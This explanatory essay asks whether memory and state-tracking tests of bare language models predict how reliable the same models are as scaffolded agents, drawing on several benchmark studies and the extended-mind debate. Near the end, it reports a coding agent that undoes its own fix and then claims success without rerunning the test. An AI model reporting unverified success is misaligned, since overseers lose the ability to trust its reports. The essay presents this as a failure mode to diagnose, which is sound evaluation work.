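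A simple mismatch of this kind occurred in MedicalHarness. In one version of a scaffold, the model had to search for a tool and then use it through a special command. Models found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the scaffold rejected the call. With Qwen3.6 this happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs, and the model used three times as many tokens for the same score. It may have learned to call tools by name in training, but the experiment doesn't show this.

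We know much less about how much a familiar scaffold helps. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no clear advantage in METR's comparison, and Fable 5 did worse on CEO-Bench when it used Claude Code. A scaffold from the model's own developer doesn't guarantee a good fit either, since gpt-oss-120b completed none of the medical browser tasks in OpenAI's Codex. But both scaffolds are designed for coding, not for the company management and insurance paperwork that these last two tests involve.

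METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a variant that might be much better at using the Codex scaffold. METR's author doubts that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would still be a large effect. A proper test would run both models in both Codex and Triframe, and METR tested only two of these four combinations. If GPT-5-Codex's lead over GPT-5 were much larger in Codex than in Triframe, that would suggest that part of its improvement depends on the scaffold.

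### Separating memory from everything else

Nearly all of these studies replace one whole scaffold with another, which changes the instructions, tools, stopping rules and handling of history together. In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the improved scaffold scored 3.5 to 7 points higher than the minimal one. It shortened the history, but it also had simpler tool descriptions and retried failed calls, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better memory. In the five medical scaffolds, summaries occurred in only 2 to 5% of runs, too few to explain much.

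Wang and colleagues therefore built a scaffold called MH-Lab, in which they could switch off one part at a time. They limited the input to about 65,000 tokens so that the history would actually fill up. With every part switched on, Qwen3.6 answered 88% of the questions about patient histories and completed 44% of the browser tasks, while gpt-oss-120b managed 72% and 18%. Switching off each part changed these results by the following number of percentage points:

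| Part switched off | Qwen3.6, histories | Qwen3.6, browser | gpt-oss-120b, histories | gpt-oss-120b, browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | −12 | −39 | +6 | −17 |
| Written plan | −4 | 0 | −1 | −18 |
| Direct access to tools | −14 | 0 | −6 | −15 |

Almost no browser task succeeded without summaries. The agent's history outgrew the context window in 67 of Qwen3.6's 72 runs, so most runs could not continue. An agent therefore needs some way to shorten its history once the window is full, but this result doesn't show whether summaries help a model that still has room. On the patient histories, which were available as files, removing the summaries hurt Qwen3.6 and, if anything, slightly helped gpt-oss-120b.

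The written plan made no difference to Qwen3.6's success in the browser, but without it gpt-oss-120b completed practically nothing, and its typical run ended after 63 turns instead of 176. The plan therefore narrowed Qwen3.6's lead from about 44 points to 26. Summaries widened the gap between the models from about 4 points to 26, because without them both models finished too few tasks for the difference to show.

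## Do bare-model tests still predict reliability once an agent has these tools?

Tools can change how much models differ, as they did in MH-Lab, but two models are too few to show whether a cognitive test still predicts the differences. To find out, researchers would have to give many models the test, run the same models as agents in at least two scaffolds, and compare how well test scores correlate with reliability in each. None of the studies described so far does all of this. A full study may exist, since the literature is growing fast, but for now the answer has to rely on experiments that each cover part of the design.

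A study would need many models to detect whether scaffolding makes a test less predictive. Suppose a test's correlation with reliability falls from 0.6 in the plain loop to 0.3 in a scaffold with notes, a serious loss of predictive power. With a separate group of models for each setup, researchers would need about 110 models per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running the same models in both setups would reduce that number, perhaps by half. CogBattery tested 54 models but ran none of them as agents, and most comparisons of scaffolds cover ten models or fewer.

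### A state-tracking test and ten agent tasks

*WMF-AM* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct test. It tested 28 models on the same kind of sum as *WMIP*, where a model applies several changes to someone's score and replies with only the final number. The same models also attempted ten multi-step tasks as agents in a ReAct loop.

Kendall's τ between the two sets of scores was 0.595. This is the share of model pairs that were in the same order on both tests, minus the share that were in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, about 80% of pairs were therefore in the same order on the sums and the agent tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

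That is a fairly strong link for such a short test, but the agent scores are imprecise. Each agent attempted each task only once, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 points, and the scores don't measure how consistently an agent succeeds. Among the 14 models that scored at least 70% as agents, τ was only 0.293, which could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 got every sum right but completed only half of the agent tasks.

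Hou and colleagues argue that a model that can't follow five changes in one pass is unlikely to keep a coherent record over five turns with tools. But an agent doesn't have to do the work in one pass, because it writes something at every turn and can reread it at the next. When the researchers let the models write out their steps on the sums, 20 of the 28 scored at least 90%.

The sums may have predicted agent performance simply because stronger models are better at both. The researchers also gave the models sums in which the changes cancel out, such as gaining 3 points and then losing 3, so the answer is always the starting score. These sums require a model to read the changes but not to keep a running total. In an early version of the study, with 15 models, performance on them had no relation to agent performance (τ was −0.03). With all 28 models, τ was 0.381, which the researchers attribute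 to general capability. The ordinary sums still predicted agent performance significantly better than the cancelling ones, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.45.

A later version compares 18 models' scores with their agentic scores on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. Here the state-tracking sums did worse than simpler tests:

| Test of the model | τ with BFCL agentic score |
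|---|---|
| State tracking, answer only | 0.449 |
| Plain arithmetic | 0.687 |
| State tracking with written steps | 0.719 |

The best predictor was the version that gave the model somewhere to write, as an agent has, so the results don't support the idea that agents most need to be able to track a total without writing. The order of the three tests isn't certain, though, because with 18 models, chance alone typically moves τ by about 0.17 when there is no relation.

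The study with 28 models also partly compares scaffolds. In one condition, the researchers removed the history from the agent tasks, and the agent score changed by 0.30 on average. It would bear directly on the central question if the sums predicted performance better with the history than without it, or the reverse. The average change isn't enough to determine this, because it doesn't show which models changed most.

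### People with reminders

Psychologists have made this comparison with people. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's 2016 review, *Cognitive Offloading*, covers physical actions people use to make a task less mentally demanding, from writing a list to turning their head to read a tilted page. In one of Gilbert's standard tasks, people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag a few of them, such as number 7, to a different edge. When reminders are allowed, they can move circle 7 next to its special edge at the start, so that its position serves as a reminder when they reach it.

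In *Individual differences in working memory capacity predict benefits to memory from intention offloading* (2022), Hunter Ball, Gilbert and colleagues tested people's working-memory capacity and gave them tasks that required remembering such intentions, with and without reminders. People with higher capacity carried out more of their intentions when they had to rely on memory, but the difference disappeared when they could use reminders. In people, then, an external aid can apparently stop a memory test from predicting performance on a task that depends on memory.

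This may not apply to agents, for two reasons. First, if reminders bring nearly everyone close to a perfect score, the task has become too easy and there is little variation left for any test to predict. Second, these reminders are about as easy to use as a note can be. Setting one takes a single movement, its wording can't be wrong, and it sits exactly where the person has to look, so almost every probability in the chain for a single note is close to 1. An agent that has to guess which details of a customer's message will matter later has a much harder job.

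People with lower capacity, who needed reminders most, also chose to use them more often. The agents in Vending-Bench showed no such tendency.

An older experiment with adults used chains of arithmetic much like the sums in *WMF-AM*. According to Hou and colleagues, Klaus Oberauer and colleagues found in 2001 that the chains became much harder when people had to take the numbers from a memorized list instead of the screen. A language model always has the numbers in its prompt, so even the bare model avoids this part of the human difficulty, and a reminder can't reduce it any further.

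### Ten models with and without a scratchpad

Khanal and colleagues ran the same ten models with and without a scratchpad, though their study has no cognitive test. If the scratchpad had greatly changed the models' ranking, no test of the bare model could have predicted both rankings well. The ranks below come from the study's published averages. "Long" covers every task that would take a person more than half an hour. The first two columns use partial credit, and the last two use complete success in the plain loop, on tasks of up to five minutes and of two hours or more.

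| Model | Long, plain loop | Long, scratchpad | Short | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral 24B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

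Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well two such columns agree. With *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* as the number of models, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Between the plain loop and the scratchpad, three adjacent pairs swap ranks, so Σ*d*² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/990, or 0.96. Between short and very long tasks, Σ*d*² is 32 and ρ is 0.81 (0.80 with a correction for ties). We calculated both correlations ourselves.

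The first figure does rule something out. If a test correlates with one column at *r*₁, and that column correlates with another at *r*₂, then the test's correlation with the other column must lie within

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²))

If a test's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.8 with their ranking in the plain loop, its correlation with their ranking in the scratchpad scaffold would therefore be between 0.61 and 0.93. The scratchpad could not have made a good predictor useless for these ten models.

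The figures support few further conclusions. The models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and on short tasks they fall into three groups. Four succeed on 93 to 95% of runs, four on 74 to 81%, and the last two on 54% and 25%. The same groups appear in every column. If the order within each group were random, the correlation between short and very long tasks would still average 0.87, which is higher than the actual 0.81. Within the middle group, the order on very long tasks is nearly the reverse of the order on short ones (ρ is −0.8). The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but the short-task results did not help in choosing among those four models.

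Success on short tasks is also not a cognitive diagnostic, because it is measured on the same agent in the same scaffold, doing smaller jobs of the same three kinds. A letter game played by the bare model would differ much more from the long tasks it was meant to predict. The scratchpad was a mild change, since the full history stayed in the context window. A scaffold that replaced the model's history could change the models' ranking more.

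The models' ranking changed more with the kind of work than with the scratchpad. On tasks longer than half an hour, the rank correlation between software engineering and web research is 0.79, again by our calculation. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 24B succeed about equally often on short tasks (75% and 74%). On the longer tasks, Mistral leads by 70% to 12% in software but Llama leads by 68% to 46% in web research, so no single memory score could predict both results.

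### Tools that narrow the gap and tools that widen it

The evidence on particular tools is mixed. If tools help weaker models more, they shrink the differences in reliability that a bare-model test could predict. If only strong models can use the tools well, those differences remain or grow, and the test may predict reliability as well as before or better.

In several studies, scaffolding narrowed the gaps between models. Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write reminders, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on customer-service tasks by 6.8 percentage points but Opus's own by only 2.5, though Sonnet's reminders came from a stronger model. The belief-state scaffold of Luo and colleagues and the original ComtradeBench scaffold also narrowed the gaps.

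Evidence for the second pattern is thinner. Anthropic reported that a stronger model gained more from a note file in a card game. Lin and colleagues reported that stronger models make better use of a searchable log, but they didn't compare it with a simpler scaffold. Xu and colleagues found that the gain from schemas also depended on the model, but it didn't follow the model's overall strength.

Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad fits neither pattern. Across the ten models, the correlation between a model's score in the plain loop and the change in its score with the scratchpad was −0.11. Kimi K2.5, which lost the most, and MiniMax M2.5, which lost the least, are both among the strongest models.

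As with note files, which pattern holds may depend on whether the working model has to do the memory work itself. The human experiments fit this idea because their reminders take little skill. The belief-state scaffold fits less well, since each model wrote its own updates and the weakest model still had the largest gains on most benchmarks.

A narrower gap also doesn't necessarily mean a weaker correlation. Suppose reliability rises in a straight line with the test score, plus some variation that the test can't explain, and the correlation is 0.8. A tool that halves the slope and leaves the other variation alone reduces the correlation to 0.55. If the tool halves the other variation as well, the correlation stays at 0.8, even though the models are half as far apart. A tool that doubles the slope raises the correlation to 0.94, unless using the tool depends on some skill that the test doesn't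 measure. To tell whether a tool causes decoupling, researchers have to look at how closely the models follow the line, not just at the average gain of the weak and strong models.

### Memory or general capability?

A memory test might predict an agent's reliability only because stronger models do better at almost everything. There is good evidence that cognitive tests largely track general capability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), ten models' total scores on a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 ordinary benchmarks. If general capability correlates with agent reliability at, say, 0.7, a test that correlates with general capability at 0.86 will correlate with reliability at about 0.60 (0.86 × 0.7), even if it measures nothing else relevant to reliability.

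To check for this, researchers calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two scores after they account for a third. If *D* is the diagnostic, *R* is reliability and *G* is general capability, the formula is

*r*(*D*,*R* given *G*) = (*r*(*D*,*R*) − *r*(*D*,*G*) × *r*(*R*,*G*)) / √((1 − *r*(*D*,*G*)²)(1 − *r*(*R*,*G*)²))

When Hou and colleagues accounted for scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the τ between their state-tracking sums and agent performance fell from 0.595 to 0.302. They advise caution about the remaining correlation because the sample is small and many of the models are related. Part of it may also reflect general capability that MMLU doesn't measure. For the 20 models with scores on all the tests they compared, MMLU predicted agent performance slightly better than the sums did (0.603 against 0.569).

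The drop can be much steeper. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 45 models on 13 document-reading tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after an adjustment for each model's performance on the other tasks. Pairs of tasks from the same family still correlated at 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the rest. These aren't agent tasks, but they show that scores on different tests can correlate mainly because some models are better overall.

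*SkillEval* (2026) suggests that estimates of a model's skills add little to plain scores on similar questions. The method estimates how well each model has mastered particular skills, then checks the estimates against new questions. When the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy, the estimates still correlated with accuracy on the matching skill at 0.35, so they contained more than general ability. But the correlation was 0.22 even when the researchers shuffled which questions belonged to which skill, so much of it had little to do with the skills themselves. When they adjusted for accuracy on 38 narrow groups of questions, the correlation fell to 0.021.

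CogBattery points the same way, since its "working memory" tests predicted one another no better than they predicted tests in other groups. It also shows that adjusting for model size alone is not enough, because models of the same size can differ a great deal in general ability. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from the scores, the main shared dimension still accounted for 27% of the variation, down from 39%.

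General capability does not explain everything, however. In the neuropsychological study, a visual version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, correlated at 0.87 with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 but at only 0.09 with the general average. The study tested only six models, so the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99, and the two tests are fairly similar. The study also found only a weak correlation (0.24) between card sorting and a task-switching benchmark, although these two should also have been closely related.

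There is also some evidence that state tracking matters in agents' work. Hou and colleagues cite a finding by Chaduvula and colleagues (2026) that inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs on τ-bench. The finding concerns what agents do during a job, though, and a run that has already gone wrong for another reason may well produce inconsistencies later.

If a memory test predicts reliability only through general capability, giving the agent notes won't break the link, because the stronger model will still plan better and make fewer mistakes. The correlation could stay high even if the notes had completely removed the model's memory limit. Here is an invented example in which the memory test correlates with general capability at 0.7:

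| | Plain loop | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| General capability and reliability | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Memory test and reliability | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Memory test and reliability, given general capability | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The memory test is still a useful predictor when the agent has notes (the correlation is 0.50), but it no longer adds anything to what a general benchmark would show. In this example the notes removed the memory limit, though the second row alone would suggest that the limit had only become a little less important.

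## Is the bare model the wrong thing to test?

Better data may eventually settle how well a memory test predicts an agent's reliability. But some people object to testing the bare model at all, on grounds that don't depend on any correlation. The argument has three premises:

1. People depend on the agent's reliability, and that belongs to the model and scaffold together.
2. In an agent with notes, summaries or retrieval, the tools do part of the remembering.
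3. A test of the bare model takes those tools away.

So the test measures a different system from the one people will use.

The first premise seems right, since the same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another. The second is truer of some agents than of others. The Vending-Bench agents had to use their memory stores to find anything older than 30,000 tokens, whereas Khanal and colleagues' scratchpad mostly repeated history that was still in the context window. The third premise is true by definition.

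The argument shows that a 3-back score shouldn't be treated as the memory capacity of an agent with notes, but the score could still help predict what the agent will do. An engine on a test bench is a different system from a car, yet its power helps predict how fast the car will accelerate.

### Otto's notebook and the cockpit

The idea that tools can do part of someone's remembering comes from philosophy and cognitive science. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) discusses players of the computer game Tetris, who have to fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape fits. If a brain implant did the same turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good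 reason to treat the button differently. Under what is now known as the parity principle, if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside.

The best-known example from Clark and Chalmers is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, the other person in the example, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it.

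For Clark and Chalmers, a notebook counts as part of the mind only if its owner, like Otto, rarely acts without consulting it, can get at it easily, and trusts it automatically. An agent that writes a summary every day and never reads one, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in Vending-Bench, fails the first condition. The third condition is awkward for anyone building an agent, because a reliable agent should sometimes doubt its notes. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks to the wrong place.

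Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) applies a similar idea to airliners. As a plane slows to land, the crew has to change the shape of the wings at certain speeds, which depend on the plane's weight. On the MD-80, the pilots choose a printed card that lists the speeds for the current weight. At 122,000 pounds, for example, the plane must fly at 227 knots or faster until the crew extends the slats and flaps, and it lands at 128 knots with the flaps fully out. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time, the pilots mark these speeds by sliding markers called speed bugs along the rims of their two airspeed indicators. After that, they only need to watch the needle approach each marker.

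Hutchins argues that the bugs give the pilots an easier task, judging whether a needle is close to a marker, rather than improving their memory. In his account, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds. He says a complete theory of individual memory would explain why the cockpit needs so many aids but not how the cockpit works. Similarly, a model's low memory score could explain why a developer gave an agent notes without showing how well the agent works with them.

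The pilots still need some working memory to hold a number in mind while they find it on the dial. Hutchins thinks swapped digits are probably the most common error when pilots read the card. But the crew does this at a quiet moment, and both pilots later check the two dials against each other and the card. An agent that keeps its own notes usually has nobody to check them.

### Why the testing question doesn't depend on where the mind ends

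Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke question, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" They suggest Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. The coupling-constitution fallacy is their name for the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind because it is connected to one. For example, nerves are connected to the muscles they control but aren't part of them.

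Adams and Aizawa say that we first need a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they admit that psychology has no well-established one. They propose that cognition must involve content whose meaning doesn't come from convention. The address in Otto's notebook doesn't meet that standard, because written words get their meaning from convention. Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*.

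We can decide what to test without settling this dispute. Even if Adams and Aizawa are right that an agent's note file is only a tool, anyone approving the agent needs to test it with the file, because the agent may process the wrong request if the file misstates Mei Davis's wishes. If Clark and Chalmers are right that the file is part of the agent's mind, developers can still move the model to another scaffold, so it may still be worth testing separately.

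Clark and Chalmers themselves allow for this. They are sympathetic to the idea of a "Naked Mind", the abilities we can use in any surroundings, and they consider the brain a proper object of study in its own right. Zhou and colleagues borrow only their practical point that performance depends on where designers draw the line between agent and environment, and take no position on what counts as a mind.

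### Reasons to test the model separately

Testing models on their own takes far fewer runs than testing them in every scaffold they might be used in. Suppose a company is considering five models for 20 products, each with its own scaffold. Running every combination on 100 tasks, eight times each, would take 80,000 runs. But testing the models alone works only to the extent that their strengths carry over between scaffolds, which varied widely across the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed.

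Scaffolds also change quickly, and even a small change, such as OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3, can make an old agent result a poor guide to current performance. A bare-model score remains valid as long as the model and the test stay the same.

Another reason is that tools fail. Clark and Chalmers note that Otto showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark. They don't think such interruptions threaten his beliefs, but interruptions do affect reliability. If a memory store fails on one request in 100 and a job makes 50 requests, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%. Unless the scaffold handles the failure, the model has to decide whether to try again, ask the customer or guess.

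Still, a result for one component is useful only if the tester can say how it would affect the job. For example, Pushkin and Abbé found letters missing from o4-mini's long rows of Rs. This suggests trouble for an agent that has to rewrite such rows itself, but not for one that uses a program to do it. It is much harder to say which step in handling a customer's return would go wrong because a model confuses 2-back with 1-back.

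The line between the model and its tools is also hard to draw. Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who thinks best by writing, and a bare model that writes out its steps is doing something similar. How much a model may write can change its score as much as it did in *WMIP*, so a tester has to state the amount allowed. To predict how an agent will do, it usually makes sense to let the model write as much as the agent will be allowed to, which fits Hou and colleagues' comparison with BFCL.

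### Testing what the tools leave to the model

An agent with perfect external memory still has to choose what to record, check its notes at the right time, notice when a note is out of date, and decide what to believe when a note conflicts with an observation. Tests of these abilities are much more clearly related to the agent's job than letter games are.

Choosing what to record is hard to test on its own. Benchmarks such as LongMemEval and BEAM score the final answer, but a wrong answer may come from a bad record, a bad search or a misreading of the right record.

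The published scores Lin and colleagues collected show the difficulty. On LongMemEval, with about 50 stored conversations, the memory systems Mem0 and Hindsight are almost tied at 94.4% and 94.6%. On BEAM's 10-million-token histories, Hindsight leads 64.1 to 48.6. But Mem0 used GPT-5 to answer the questions and Hindsight used Gemini 3 Pro, so the gap may have little to do with what each system recorded. To test the records alone, researchers could have several models take notes on the same conversation, then have one other model answer questions from each set of notes without seeing the conversation.

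Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test whether a model notices that an old memory no longer holds. In one of their examples, a user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the same user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's answers to questions like these:

- Does the user still commute by bicycle?
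- Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first question asks directly about the old belief, the second assumes that it is still true, and the third requires the model to take the injury into account without a hint. The benchmark has 1,200 questions about 400 such scenarios, which are embedded in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. The best model answered only 55.2% correctly.

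Lost information can't explain all of these failures. Whenever the full history fit in the context window, Chao and colleagues gave it to the models that had no memory system. They found that systems often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it, and that models often accepted an outdated assumption in a question.

Some of the expected answers are debatable, though. In another example, a user who has got used to life in Portland later complains of dry heat and a scorpion in a boot. The model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday, and a careful assistant might ask which it is. The tests also date from May 2026 at the latest and used models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may do better.

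*StaleBench* (2026) isolates a simpler case, in which the store contains two versions of the same fact. For example, one entry might list the cyclist Peter Sagan as riding for Bora-Hansgrohe, and a later entry might list him as riding for TotalEnergies. A system that keeps everything may retrieve the old team. A system that replaces old facts first has to recognize that both entries are about the same thing. If it misses the match, both versions stay, and if it wrongly matches two entries, it may delete something true. The benchmark varies how hard the match is to recognize, and compares overwriting an old fact with keeping it but marking it as invalid.

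### Acting at the right time

Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it in agents over a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its errands are due. There are 81 scored errands, and the menu of actions also contains decoys. Some errands have a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Others depend on an event, such as an appointment slot opening in an online portal. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it asks for them.

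An agent could catch every errand by attempting all of them at every step, so the score also penalizes false alarms:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of errands done when due, *FP* the number of actions taken when they weren't due, and *FN* the number of due errands missed. If an agent does 50 of 81 errands on time, misses the other 31 and takes 23 actions that weren't due, its F1 is 100/154, or about 65%.

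That is roughly the best result in the study, which tried eight models in eight setups. In the abstract, 65.1% is the score of an agent with GPT-5.4, but in the results section it is an average over models. If it is an average, the best single agent probably did better. Each combination went through the same week only once, so the scores don't show how consistent the agents are.

In the setup that averaged 65.1%, agents could switch on a regular reminder to check the hidden sources. Agents that kept a to-do list averaged 62.8% and raised the fewest false alarms of the competitive setups. When the scaffold forced a reminder every 30 minutes, the average fell to 57.8% because of false alarms. Forced reminders gave the best results on errands that required checking a hidden source other than the clock, but agents still caught only 15.8% of these errands. A to-do list does little for such an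 errand if the agent never checks whether the appointment slot has opened.

Even when an agent finds the right intention in a store, it still faces a problem that *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes as deciding which remembered intention, if any, to act on now. The paper's proposed system keeps unfinished intentions with the evidence for them, so that the agent can reconsider them as circumstances change.

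### Changing one thing in a complete run

These benchmarks test particular abilities, but an agent's failure often involves several parts at once. In October 2026, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, proposed running the complete agent on an ordinary task, then running it again with one controlled change. They would score the agent from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria and report all five scores instead of an average:

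| Criterion | Part of the agent | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control flow | Details that should or shouldn't matter |
| Temporal continuity | Memory | Adds contradictory facts, delays the use of a fact or extends the run past the context window |
| Multimodal coordination | Tools | Which tools or kinds of input are available |
| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Puts errors into tool results |
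| Metacognitive monitoring | Usually missing | Varies the difficulty and includes unsolvable tasks |

The second criterion covers conflicts between notes and observations. According to Upreti and colleagues, current agents sometimes paraphrase a tool result to agree with what was already in their context, when the result should have changed their conclusion. A tester could check for this by putting a wrong delivery date in an agent's notes and seeing whether the agent corrects it after looking up the order.

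Upreti and colleagues also describe a coding agent that fixes a comparison by changing "<" to "<=". The agent accidentally restores the "<" in a later edit, then reports success without running the test again. A pass-or-fail benchmark would record only the failure. In their proposal, they trace the failure to poor memory of the first edit, poor revision of the plan and the lack of a final check.

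This benchmark is still a plan, with no experimental results. Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with equal overall scores will have different profiles, and that these differences will forecast different failures in use. They also expect progress on single-prompt benchmarks to be partly independent of progress on their five criteria, but say that this needs testing. The criteria overlap, so one mistake can lower several scores. Someone also has to read the record of the run to learn whether a low memory score means the agent stored the wrong thing or failed to find the right one.

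A low memory score also doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold caused it. To find out, a tester could keep the scaffold and replace the model, or keep the model and replace its notes with an automatic reminder that is always correct, as Serval did.

### Which test for which decision

Someone choosing a model can use component tests to narrow down a long list, if there is evidence that the tests predict success in similar agents. For an agent that will keep notes on customers, *STALE* is probably more relevant than digit span. The last two or three candidates should then run in the intended scaffold, because models with similar test scores can easily rank in a different order there.

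Approving a deployment requires repeatedly testing the exact agent people will use on tasks like the real ones. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure, so supporting a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300 flawless runs. No diagnostic score can replace them. Some additional runs should include a wrong note or an unavailable memory store. The tests need repeating if the scaffold changes substantially.

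To explain a failure, the tester can go back to a saved point in the run and change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent processed the wrong request for Mei Davis. If the run succeeds after the tester corrects the note about what she wanted, the agent probably wrote the note badly or didn't keep it up to date. If the note was already correct and the run succeeds when the scaffold makes the agent open it, the agent failed to look in time. The tester needs to run each version several times, since an agent may succeed the second time by luck.

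If the agent still fails with the correct note in its prompt, better storage won't help. The tester can then give that exact prompt to the bare model a few dozen times to see whether the model usually gets this step wrong or the failure was a one-off.
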